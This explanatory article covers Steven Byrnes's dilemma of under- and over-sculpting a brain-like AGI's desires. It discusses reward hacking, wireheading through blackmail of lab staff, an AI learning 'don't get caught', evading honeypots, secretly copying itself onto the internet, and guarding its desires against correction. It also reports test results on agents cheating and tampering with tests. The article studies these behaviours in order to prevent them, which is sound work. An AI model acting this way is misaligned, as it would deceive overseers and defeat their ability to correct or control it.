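# Byrnes's dilemma of under-sculpting and over-sculpting an AGI's desires

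## How a brain-like AGI would learn what to want

The dilemma of under-sculpting and over-sculpting is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that want what their designers intended. Steven Byrnes described it in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in August 2025, and restated and partly corrected it in July 2026. It concerns a future AI with a learning algorithm that keeps adjusting its desires towards a reward function, the fixed code that scores what happens as good or bad. If the adjustment continues, the AI ends up exploiting errors in that code (over-sculpting). If someone stops or limits the adjustment, the AI keeps desires that depend on accidents of its training and whose meaning shifts as it learns more about the world (under-sculpting).

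Byrnes uses "sculpting" to mean adjusting an AGI's desires. This differs from "reward shaping", an older term for adding extra rewards to speed up learning.

### The question Byrnes is trying to answer

Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on AI safety in Boston as a Research Fellow at Astera, an institute that has funded him since August 2022. Before that, he blogged about the subject as a hobby. He starts from the hypothesis that human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. Nobody understands that algorithm today, but he expects someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something like it. The result would be brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that matches human abilities by using learning methods like the brain's.

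Byrnes's focus on brain-like AGI puts him in a minority, since he estimates that more than nine in ten alignment researchers work on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He guesses that these models will level off before they reach AGI by his demanding definition, though he acknowledged in his December 2025 annual review, *My AGI safety research*, that they had not levelled off yet. Even if his guess is wrong, the dilemma applies if anyone builds brain-like agents, and he presents his work as contingency planning for that case.

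Such an agent would learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical score. Its programmers would have to write the reward function that produces this score. Byrnes says evolution gave humans the equivalent in the form of innate drives, including an aversion to pain, a drive to eat when hungry, and various social drives. He thinks nobody knows what reward function would keep an AI from ending up indifferent to whether people live or die.

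The choice of reward function matters because this small piece of code has a large effect on what an agent learns. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes gives the example of an agent like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. If the agent receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing at the board game Reversi, it gets better and better at winning. With the signs swapped, the same program becomes extremely good at losing, which is in effect a different game. Yet Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it.

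The 2025 post came fairly late in this programme. Byrnes finished a 15-part introduction in 2022, announcing it in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*. He then spent years on neuroscience, trying to identify the innate drives that make people compassionate and inclined to follow norms, and published a sketch of an answer in 2024. In 2025 he turned to what he calls the technical alignment problem: how to build an AGI that really has whatever motivations its designers intended. He compared working on this problem to wading through mud.

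Since at least 2022, Byrnes had had two kinds of plan in mind. One was to edit the AI's desires directly, for example to make it want to follow the law. The other was to write a better reward function, modelled on human social instincts, and let the desires follow from it. Partway through 2025, he decided that these were two points on a single spectrum, an idea he worked out in the sculpting post. In the December review, he wrote, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks."

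That same month he called for reward function design to become its own research field, and published a companion glossary, *Reward Function Design*, with five "frames", the fifth of which is under-sculpting versus over-sculpting. The others concern whether a reward depends on the agent's thoughts or only on its outward behaviour, how misalignment divides into "inner" and "outer", whether desires are about future states of the world, and whether generalization happens before or after the reward signal. Byrnes admits that he has no single account that connects the five. When he revised the introductory series in January 2026, he added reward function design to its list of recommended research programmes, as he reported in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

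### Two things that learn

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a yet-to-be-invented variety of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". "Model-based" means that the agent uses a model of the world to predict what its actions would lead to. The "actor" proposes things to do, and the "critic" learns from past rewards to judge whether something is a good idea. The critic's learned estimate is called the value function, which in Byrnes's scheme is the agent's desires.

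The introduction to Byrnes's Valence series (2023) illustrates the parts with a ball. If you expect a ball to bounce and it lands with a thud, you won't expect that ball to bounce next time. The wrong prediction is enough to update your world-model, without any reward. But if you drop the ball on your foot to see what happens, and it really hurts, dropping balls on your foot will also start to seem like a bad idea.

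In the sculpting post, Byrnes distinguishes two learning algorithms, both of which he thinks run throughout every person's life. One learns about the world from the senses and finds good plans given what the agent currently believes and wants. The other uses the reward function to update what the agent wants. He contrasts learning a fact with enjoying an activity. If somebody tells you that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, your beliefs change but your desires don't. If you try a new activity and find it very pleasant, you will want to do it again. This second algorithm can also remove desires, as when a depressed person finds old hobbies unpleasant and stops wanting to do them.

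The fact about Kampala may still change what you do, because decisions depend on your expectations as well as your desires. For example, a traveller who already wants to see the Ugandan parliament will now book a different ticket.

The broad claim that brains learn from reward is easy to defend, but the details are disputed. Research going back to 1997 suggests that neurons that release dopamine signal the gap between expected and actual reward, which is the quantity the desire-updating algorithm would need. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, calls this theory well established but notes that recent work has challenged its simple form, and that dopamine may also track errors about movement or about how attention-grabbing something is. Byrnes says that the brain doesn't exactly match any algorithm in the current machine-learning literature. The dilemma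 still requires only a rough division between a part that learns facts and a part that learns wants.

### The update rule

For the desire-updating algorithm Byrnes has in mind "temporal-difference learning or similar". Temporal-difference learning is a standard method, and its core is one line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation and s′ is its situation one step later. V(s) is the agent's current estimate of how much reward lies ahead from s, and V(s′) is the same estimate for s′. r is the reward the agent receives on this step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right".

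The expression in square brackets is the prediction error. It compares the agent's estimate before the step, V(s), with a better-informed estimate made after it, which is the reward just received plus the agent's estimate for the state it reached. If the step went better than expected, the error is positive and V(s) rises; if it went worse, V(s) falls.

Suppose someone tries a new sport whose value starts at 0. Each session brings a reward of 10, nothing of note comes afterwards (so V(s′) = 0), and α is 0.1. The value is 1 after one session, 1.9 after two and 2.71 after three, and it gradually approaches 10. Desire also spreads backwards to whatever leads up to the reward. The walk to the sports hall brings no reward of its own, but it leads to a situation now worth 2.71, so with γ = 0.9 the next walk raises the value of walking there from 0 to about 0.24. After enough repetitions, the person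 will feel drawn to set out.

If α is 0, the bracketed term adds nothing, however large it is, and V(s) never changes again. In the simplest case, this is what stopping the sculpting means. Beliefs keep changing, because the world-model has its own learning rule, which is driven by errors in predicting the senses and does not include α.

An agent with frozen desires could still learn new ways to get what it already wants. In an example that Byrnes uses for another purpose in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), you see a man called Ahmed standing in a queue, and a few minutes later he gets ice cream. The agent would learn from this that queueing there leads to ice cream, and if it already liked ice cream, it would have a reason to join the queue. But it could not come to want more of an unfamiliar flavour by trying it and enjoying it.

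The formula simplifies what Byrnes has in mind. In the textbook version, V scores situations, but his value function scores thoughts, including thoughts about plans the agent has not carried out. The concepts in those thoughts belong to the world-model, so they keep changing even when the values attached to them do not, and this causes much of the trouble with under-sculpting.

### Would a frozen agent still be any good?

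If both algorithms keep running, the AGI's desires match the reward function, including its flaws, more and more closely. One could try to prevent this by switching off one of the algorithms. Byrnes rules out switching off the belief-learner, because an AGI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. He considers it "less crazy" to switch off the desire-updater, or better, to switch it off only in some circumstances.

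Byrnes says in a footnote that this might cripple the AI to some extent, depending on where its competence comes from. Some competence comes from foresight, in which the agent uses its world-model to predict where a plan will lead. That does not require new desires. Some comes from learned habits, which do depend on desire-updates. He likens these habits to a cache of answers that the agent would otherwise have to work out afresh each time. If a capable agent turns out to need such updates, he thinks its designers could keep the resulting desires too weak to override the ones that matter for safety.

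This is plausible for an agent that plans far ahead, but much less so for one that does not. Jensen simulates a small agent on a grid, with a cliff to avoid (−100), a goal to reach (+50) and −1 for every other step. The agent can look only one step ahead, so it relies on its value function for anything further away. Early in training, it has learned that the cliff is bad but not where the goal is. If its values were frozen at that point, it would never learn where the goal is. Byrnes's answer therefore depends heavily on planning, and since nobody has built a brain-like AGI, no experiment can show how much planning would help.

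In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of the introductory series, Byrnes points out that the value function starts out random. The agent therefore needs some sculpting before it has any sensible desires to preserve.

### Why the reward can arrive too late

A mistaken desire could last even if the reward function keeps correcting desires, because the reward function scores what happens, while the learned value function scores the plans the agent is considering. The agent drops a plan that scores badly and thinks of another, until one scores well and it goes ahead. The reward function adjusts the value function only after the agent has acted.

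That is good enough for most plans. Byrnes worries about plans that may leave no useful next time, such as rewriting the reward function itself or smuggling a copy of the AI out of the lab, since a low score afterwards would not bring the copy back.

The value function is also least reliable on these plans. It has learned from situations the agent has been in, and it has to estimate a new idea's value from its resemblance to old ones. Jensen's grid agent is a very small-scale example. Late in training, its values are about right along its usual route, but it still hasn't learned the value of distant squares that it rarely or never visits. A competent AGI will keep coming up with ideas that are very different from the situations it has learned from.

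In Byrnes's favourite example of the value function overruling the reward function, many people refuse ever to try a highly addictive drug. Their innate reward function would score the drug as very good if they took it, but their value function scores the *idea* of taking it as bad. Because they never take it, the reward function never corrects the value function. An alcoholic may also take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which more or less edits the reward function to agree with the value function. We applaud this because we side with the person, but a programmer who had written an agent's reward function, and was counting on it to determine what the agent wants, would have less reason to be pleased if the agent did the same.

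### Misalignment with and without updates

Before the sculpting post, Byrnes divided alignment failures into outer and inner. An AI is outer-aligned if its reward function gives high scores for what the designer wanted and low scores for what the designer did not want. It is inner-aligned if its value function correctly predicts the reward that a plan would bring. Failures of outer alignment are called specification gaming or reward hacking, and failures of inner alignment are called goal misgeneralization. The terms "inner" and "outer" come from a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which used them for a somewhat different set-up, and Byrnes warns readers not to confuse the two usages.

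The scheme runs into difficulty over wireheading, where an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. If the value function predicted reward perfectly, a plan to hack the reward code and set the score to infinity would look extremely attractive, and the agent would carry it out. But an imperfect value function is inner misalignment by definition. Byrnes calls this a Catch-22. His way out is to judge each update by whether it moves the agent's desires towards or away from what the designer intended, rather than asking whether the value function matches the reward function. He wants to prevent updates that make hacking the reward more appealing, even though they improve inner alignment by making the prediction more accurate.

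The sculpting post applies that way of thinking to the two old categories. In goal misgeneralization, an AGI's motivations go wrong because its desires were not updated, and in specification gaming, they go wrong because the updates made its desires worse.

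## When desires are updated too much: exploiting errors in the reward

Specification gaming is a familiar problem in small systems. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes recalls a program called PlayFun that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. *Reward Function Design* mentions a coding task that gives points for passing unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program. An AI can get a high score by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. In both cases, the reward function measured something close to what the designers wanted, but the program could score well without doing what they intended.

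Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to do the same kind of thing with far worse results.

### From a flawed reward to a bad plan

Byrnes starts by claiming that every reward function anyone can currently write has errors. Suppose programmers want an AI to support human well-being, so they reward it whenever people give it positive feedback. The AI can get that feedback by helping people, but also by kidnapping their families and demanding it. If the programmers reward signs of happiness instead, the AI can alter people so that they show more of those signs. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes invites readers to write any reward code for human well-being and promises to explain how an AI could game it. This challenge doesn't prove that every reward function can be gamed, and Byrnes is still looking for one that would hold up.

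Programmers could also train a classifier on many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour instead of writing the rule by hand. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that an AI that can fool a human observer can also fool a classifier trained on that observer's labels, and that classifiers are notorious for giving strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs. He adds that a penalty for straying into unfamiliar territory might help, but would also stop the AI from having new ideas.

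The temporal-difference update treats a reward given by mistake like any other reward, so learning itself pulls the AGI toward exploiting the mistake. Byrnes compares this pull to a river flowing to the sea. Designers can try to manage the flow, but he thinks they should expect the learning algorithm to get around their efforts in a way they hadn't thought of.

It doesn't help much if the AI understands what its designers meant. Many researchers who work on language models find the old worry that an AI would take requests too literally, like a genie, slightly comic, because a chatbot asked for help with paperclips clearly understands what the user means. Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 2* that a brain-like AGI would get its desires from a reward function written in code. It could know that nobody wanted the kidnapping, but this would be just another fact about the world and wouldn't by itself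 change what the AGI wanted.

Finally, the agent has to find the flaws in its reward. An agent that learned by blind trial and error might never stumble on kidnapping. A brain-like AGI would use its world-model to look for plans, and a good planner can succeed on the first try, as people sometimes do with a coup. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best possible strategy in a complicated environment. He argues only that, other things equal, the AGI will tend to game its reward more the longer both learning algorithms run.

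Wireheading is a special case of specification gaming. For instance, the agent might blackmail lab staff into setting its reward to the maximum. Better rules about what to reward don't remove this option, because a reward function could match its designers' wishes in every ordinary situation and still run on a computer that somebody can tamper with.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented for this reference. An agent repeats a one-step task, and a human rater scores each attempt. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, and the agent already values it at 0.8. Pressuring the rater earns 1.0, but the agent starts out averse to this and values it at −1. The learning rate α is 0.1.

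Each time the agent pressures the rater, the update moves the value of doing so a tenth of the way towards 1.0. The gap starts at 2 and shrinks by a tenth with every trial, so after n trials the value is

1 − 2(0.9)^n

This gives a value of −0.8 after one trial, about 0.30 after 10 and about 0.78 after 21. The value passes 0.8 on the 22nd trial, and from then on the agent would rather pressure the rater than do honest work.

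An agent that never tries pressuring the rater never learns any of this. If it always picks the option it values most, it will stick to honest work forever, because −1 is below 0.8. Something has to prompt the first attempt, such as random exploration or a milder act that resembles pressure. Byrnes thinks the change can be gradual, from sycophancy to manipulation to mind control. He played this point down after a reader criticized it, and he grants that AI assistants could perhaps keep a comparably powerful AI from going very far in this direction.

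Now suppose the designers set α to 0 after the agent has pressured the rater 15 times. The value of pressuring is then about 0.59, so the agent still prefers honest work. Stopping early works here because the agent preferred honest work from the start. If it had initially preferred pressuring the rater, stopping early would have preserved the wrong preference.

### Why ordinary early stopping may not help

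Early stopping is a standard remedy for overfitting, where a model learns the noise in its data along with the real pattern. In the textbook account, the real pattern is simple and the model learns it first, so stopping early can keep the model from learning the noise. Other remedies, known collectively as regularization, work similarly. Weight decay keeps the model's weights small, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

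For an AGI, the designers' intention would be the real pattern and the errors in the reward function would be the noise. The AGI would learn the intended desire first and the loopholes later. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described a similar possibility in "Alignment by Default" (2020). As Byrnes summarizes it in the sculpting post, an AI trained on data about what people want could learn a fairly simple model of human values. Or it could model how people collected the data, mistakes included, and aim at whatever that process would score highly. The second model would fit the data better but would be more complicated. Wentworth hoped that some regularization, such as added noise, would lead the AI to settle on human values.

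*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, gives a formal case for early stopping as well. It studies agents trained on a proxy reward that differs somewhat from the true one. Beyond a certain point, further optimizing the proxy often makes the agent do worse by the true reward, and the paper derives a stopping rule that provably avoids this decline. The rule assumes that the designers know a limit on how far the proxy departs from the true reward, expressed as an angle between the two. Researchers can supply this limit for a small simulated world, but it is hard to see how they could when nobody can write down the true reward.

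Byrnes's own objection is that the intended desire may be neither simpler than the bad one nor learned earlier. Suppose the designers want an AI to dislike it when it misleads people. If they penalize it whenever they notice that it has misled someone, it might learn "don't be misleading" or "don't get caught being misleading". Both ideas require a model of what the other person believes, so Byrnes doubts that the first is any simpler. He is "pretty sure" that the AI would learn "don't get caught" first, because that idea is tied directly to something the AI can observe, the other person's annoyance. The AI's desires would then be wrong from the first update, and there would be no good moment to stop updating them.

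Byrnes offers no experiment to support the claim about which desire comes first, and he could hardly run one on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. But early stopping works only if the good desire reliably comes first, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to rely on it.

### Getting caught

The honesty example depends on what information goes into the reward function. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's outward actions and the state of the world. He borrowed the name from the school of psychology that studied behaviour and left thoughts and feelings out of account. By his reckoning, almost every reward function in the literature on reinforcement learning and language models is behaviorist. If nobody detects a lie, such a function has no grounds for scoring it lower than the truth. (A reward that also depended on the agent's thoughts might do better,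 and Byrnes puts some of his hopes there.)

In the post on behaviorist rewards, Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm's preference for simple ideas matters only when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Existing game-playing programs can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. A much more capable agent could similarly learn "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", even though "follow the rules" is simpler, once it had broken a few rules and found that this increased its reward.

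Designers might also set honeypots, traps in which the AI seems able to misbehave unobserved and is penalized if it does. Byrnes thinks this would mostly teach the AI to recognize traps. He compares the AI to a prisoner who tries to escape several times and is harshly punished each time. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner won't wait in his cell for the police, because the punishments taught him which escapes would fail without reducing his desire to be free. Byrnes still recommends honeypots, but as a check on whether alignment has worked.

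Byrnes's usual example of an AI with a desire not to get caught is one in a lab that would secretly send a copy of itself onto the internet if it could get away with it. The copy would be useful for almost any goal that a reward function might have instilled. It could buy computing power for an AI that wants to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one that wants to write a great scientific paper.

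A commenter on the sculpting post doubted that the desire not to get caught would explain much of an AI's deception. The commenter thought a capable AI would mislead people as a planned means to some other goal. Byrnes answered that an AI could avoid getting caught for either reason, just as a runner might avoid stubbing a toe because of an upcoming marathon or because it hurts. If the commenter is right, early stopping looks even less useful, since an AI can keep planning new deceptions after its desires have stopped changing.

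### Keeping behaviour close to a starting point

Language-model developers already use a kind of regularization against reward hacking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developers train the model to produce answers that would get good ratings. They usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs become statistically less like those of the model they started from. The reasoning is that the ratings are a reliable guide only for the sort of answers people have rated.

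Byrnes regards this as a separate problem, because the penalty keeps *behaviour* from changing and he wants to keep *desires* from changing. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never been. That desire is in his brain and may affect what he does one day, but a record of his past behaviour would not show it because it has had no effect so far.

He also expects a useful AGI to do things unlike anything in its training. He sees no other way for it to compete with out-of-control AIs, which would not be held back by a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour. Such a penalty would therefore remove much of the point of building the AGI. This second argument depends on Byrnes's view of what AGI is for, since someone who wanted an AI only for routine work could accept the penalty.

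### How far this applies to today's language models

Byrnes thinks today's language models are much less exposed to this problem, because most of their abilities come from imitation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection of mostly human writing, and it then outputs its predictions. This imitation doesn't depend on a desire to imitate, whereas humans copy people they admire and often avoid copying people they despise. Because people who write kindly usually aren't scheming, imitating them usually doesn't produce a scheming model.

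After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. Besides RLHF, this now includes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes uses made-up numbers to show how little he thinks reinforcement learning contributes. Suppose a model with random settings has a 10^−50 chance of producing a certain difficult proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, RLHF to 1% and RLVR to 30%. Pretraining has doubled the chance about 156 times, and reinforcement learning about eight times. Those last eight doublings still turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that often does, and Byrnes agrees that RLVR is important in practice.

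Byrnes expects reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to dilute the good behaviour that a model picks up from human text, because RLVR selects for success by any available means. So the more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the more his argument about brain-like AGI applies to it.

In July 2026 he restated the view in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He estimated that even if RLVR took half the computing power used in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns. He also pointed out that models still write out their reasoning in more or less readable language. RLVR generally doesn't reward readability, so if it had transformed these models, their reasoning should have drifted towards gibberish. He cited experiments in which models without RLVR, given up to a thousand attempts, solved the same problems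 as models with it, but warned that these experiments were old and didn't use the best models.

A commenter objected that some of the information in a model matters far more than the rest. The model's goals might take up very little space and still matter enormously, whereas the facts it stores about a Norwegian bakery have no bearing on alignment. Byrnes said he basically agreed, though he thought pretraining shapes goals too. He also conceded that he couldn't work out from first principles how fast RLVR dilutes a model's good behaviour. The objection seems right, and it limits what his estimate can show, because a small share of the information could still greatly change what the model is inclined to do.

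Measurements of cheating are more direct. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

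Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than Byrnes defines specification gaming. Its definition includes tampering with the scorer, but also crossing boundaries that an agent should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That might be specification gaming or just carelessness. The test also measures finished models, so it can't show which rewards in training led to the cheating.

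Still, cheating rates vary widely, even within a single company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within a week of each other in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. This suggests that details of training matter a great deal. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. Every model tried to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, with rates such as 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. CyberScoop reports that the researchers also suspected training methods, and that more capable models were no more likely to cheat. This last finding fits a little awkwardly with Byrnes's argument that better planners find more flaws, although his argument is about agents that get their abilities from reinforcement learning.

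Models may also cheat for reasons that have little to do with sculpting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The agents that copied cheats learned them from a shared record, which looks more like imitation than like a desire built up through reward.

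Byrnes takes the cheating in current models as a bad sign. If a comparatively small amount of RLVR already causes it, he expects more RLVR to cause more cheating. Models with low rates of cheating would probably not reassure him much, because he thinks companies can train away misbehaviour that is easy to see, such as the blatant lies told by OpenAI's earlier model o3. A model that had learned not to get caught would also do well on a test that counts only the cheating its testers detect. A low rate on such a test is therefore very weak evidence against his view, though a high rate would support it.

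## Three ways to limit the updating of desires

If updating an AGI's desires eventually teaches it to exploit its reward function, the obvious remedy is to update them less. Stopping all updates at a set time is too crude, since the AGI may well have formed the wrong desire by then. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers proposals to block only some updates. He and other researchers had been making such proposals for years, mostly without noticing what they had in common. The proposals differ in who or what blocks the updates: the programmers, the AGI itself, or a mechanism built into the reward function, like the one Byrnes thinks evolution built into people.

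### Putting a desire in by hand

In 2023 Byrnes proposed a plan for "mediocre alignment". It starts with an AGI that already knows much about the world, including what people mean by "human flourishing". The programmers find that concept in the AGI's world-model, perhaps by playing it videos and recording what is active inside it when someone says the words. They check that they have the right concept with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network's internal activity represents. They then edit the critic to give the concept an extremely high value. Finally, they switch off the desire-updater or, which Byrnes thinks is more realistic, alter it so that this desire never fades and no other desire becomes comparably strong.

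Byrnes compares the edit to hearing the person you most admire say that the moon is wonderful. You might start collecting moon-themed trading cards, and you would certainly oppose a plan to blow the moon up. People often attach values to concepts that it makes little sense to call good or bad, and Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to do the same. In his simple model, a thought's value is roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it, so anything involving the moon becomes more attractive.

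The AGI would still need to pick up useful habits, such as recharging its batteries, so Byrnes expects updates to continue indefinitely, with a limit on their size. As a simple illustration (not Byrnes's own design), a designer could fix the value of flourishing at 100 and cap every other value at 10. The AGI could still learn to like keeping a to-do list, up to that limit. But the cap applies to each concept separately, so if a plan's value is an average over its concepts, the score of a plan that hardly involves flourishing will depend almost entirely on the capped desires.

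The programmers also have to wait until the AGI understands flourishing, but act before it is able and willing to resist, for instance by hiding backup copies of itself. They might pick out the wrong concept, such as "a person saying the words 'human flourishing' in a video". Byrnes avoided "being helpful and accepting correction" as his example, partly because that concept is harder to find. The programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, which looks just like pretending to be helpful.

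John Wentworth had proposed something similar a year earlier in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), better known by its subtitle, "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that an AI will develop an internal concept for whatever its designers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. He also assumes that it will develop a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to achieve any goal it is given. The designers then find both and point the search at the concept. They would probably have to do this repeatedly during training, each time overriding whatever goal the AI had picked up since the last. Wentworth says this would eliminate inner misalignment, because the designers set the goal directly. They would still have to choose a good goal, and he wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

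Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to be separate in a brain-like AGI because the source code keeps them apart. The programmers would know where the values are, even if they couldn't easily tell what each one is about. Wentworth expects a single learned structure that contains both, so designers would have to locate its search process before redirecting it. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, some readers doubted that there would be a search to redirect. One pointed out that the chess program Stockfish relies on shortcuts for judging which moves are likely to win, which would be useless if its goal were changed to collecting as many pawns as possible. Wentworth argued that many shortcuts depend on the environment and carry over from one goal to another. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. He added that designers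 need only redirect the "outermost call", the top-level search that calls other searches to solve smaller problems.

This objection is weaker against Byrnes's plan, because a brain-like AGI would have a planner and a critic by design. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) called his plan one of two that seemed unusually specific and practical, and warned that promising but untested plans give developers an excuse to proceed at full speed. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023, mainly because he doubts that the inserted concept would keep its meaning.

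### An AGI that guards its own desires

An AGI might also limit the updates without anyone programming it to, by choosing to avoid experiences that would change its desires. For example, Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", since exploration in reinforcement learning means trying new actions and getting into new situations.

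The agent in the earlier example stuck to honest work and so never tried pressuring its rater, but it wasn't trying to protect its desires. To protect them deliberately, it would have to foresee how pressuring the rater would change them and refuse to do it for that reason.

Programmers would be pleased if an AGI did this to stay honest. But if it already liked pressuring people, it could use the same foresight to protect that desire from correction, by finding excuses to avoid supervised situations where honest work would be rewarded more. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, calls something similar "exploration hacking". The behaviour is always good for the AGI, which otherwise wouldn't do it, but it can be good or bad for the programmers depending on which desires it protects. Byrnes therefore finds the term's negative tone misleading.

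An AGI could also use more direct methods, since editing code is much easier than brain surgery. It might hack into itself and turn down its learning rate, or build a successor with different updating code. It might hold each update for inspection and undo the ones it disliked. Byrnes thinks it would probably block only certain kinds of change.

He expects this because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to adopt the same intermediate aims. If an agent stops wanting a particular outcome in the distant future, it will probably stop working towards it, which makes the outcome less likely. So when the agent considers a plan that would remove the desire, its current value function gives the plan a low score.

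Byrnes gives the example of a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and has spent years leading a successful disarmament project. Somebody offers him a psychedelic drug or a meditation workshop that will leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He will refuse because his project would suffer. Byrnes expects any true AGI to have some desires of this kind, since one that didn't care about the future would be ineffective.

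Still, Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to treat resistance to change as inevitable, though he calls it "a very strong default." An AGI that cares about the distant future may also have other desires that could lead it to accept or even seek out some changes. People worry about brainwashing, and radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative. But people are also often happy with how their desires have changed over the decades, and put it down to getting older and wiser. A cynic would say they are making the best of something they couldn't prevent. Byrnes thinks the example holds up anyway, but the cynic's point does weaken it, because people who can't stop their desires from changing have never had the chance to refuse.

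A commenter on the sculpting post doubted that human openness to change would carry over to AGIs far more capable than the best human minds, arguing that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of preserving them. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organization, had tried to design an agent that stably lacked the incentive to preserve its goals, and had found this unexpectedly hard. MIRI's difficulty is a good reason not to rely on the human example, although it doesn't prove that such an agent is impossible.

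The same commenter argued that some desires give an agent much more reason to preserve them than others do. If your quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible, you have no objection to wearing a mask that stops you noticing the smell. Your dislike affects you only when you notice the smell, and it doesn't make you reject plans to avoid noticing it. A desire about how the whole future goes, however, does give you a reason to reject plans to get rid of that desire. If this is right, an AGI could keep its long-term ambitions while finding ways around a simple aversion to misleading people.

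Byrnes discussed a related worry in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), partly through an imagined argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist imagines an AGI that wants to follow society's norms but also wants to fill the universe with bliss. It might gradually change the norms until they allowed it to do so. The optimist replies that caring about norms needn't be short-sighted, and that the AGI could notice this pattern in its own behaviour and object to it. Byrnes concluded that the failure could happen in practice but is avoidable in principle.

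### Omega and the aliens

Byrnes prefers to look for a better reward function, and he thinks it will have to be non-behaviorist, meaning that it depends partly on what the agent is thinking. He doesn't think that's enough on its own, since a curiosity drive is also non-behaviorist and he expects it to make misalignment worse. For some time he struggled to explain exactly how non-behaviorist rewards would prevent scheming. The sculpting post uses a thought experiment to give part of an answer.

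In a thought experiment, Omega, an all-powerful supernatural being, offers Byrnes a button. If he presses it, a slightly annoying speck of dust will land in the eye of an alien too far away for anything there to ever affect him. In exchange, Omega will prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV. Nobody will ever know, and Byrnes presses the button. Omega comes back every day with a worse deal. By day 10, the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse, and he refuses.

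Byrnes compares this with the AGI in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that learns to break rules when nobody will notice, starting with small breaches that it could easily explain away. Byrnes and the AGI both get more and more antisocial options that seem to have no downside for them, but only the AGI's desires shift towards taking those options.

Part of the explanation is that Byrnes's innate compassion produces a negative reward when he thinks about the button making the aliens suffer. He says this negative reward is as real and immediate as stubbing his toe. The AGI receives a negative reward only if somebody catches it.

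This leaves the question of how an innate drive could respond to aliens at all. Byrnes thinks compassion depends on fairly crude detectors in the brainstem, which respond to cues such as faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. A faceless alien that communicated by gurgling probably wouldn't trigger them even if it were in the room.

### A detector that learns only some of the time

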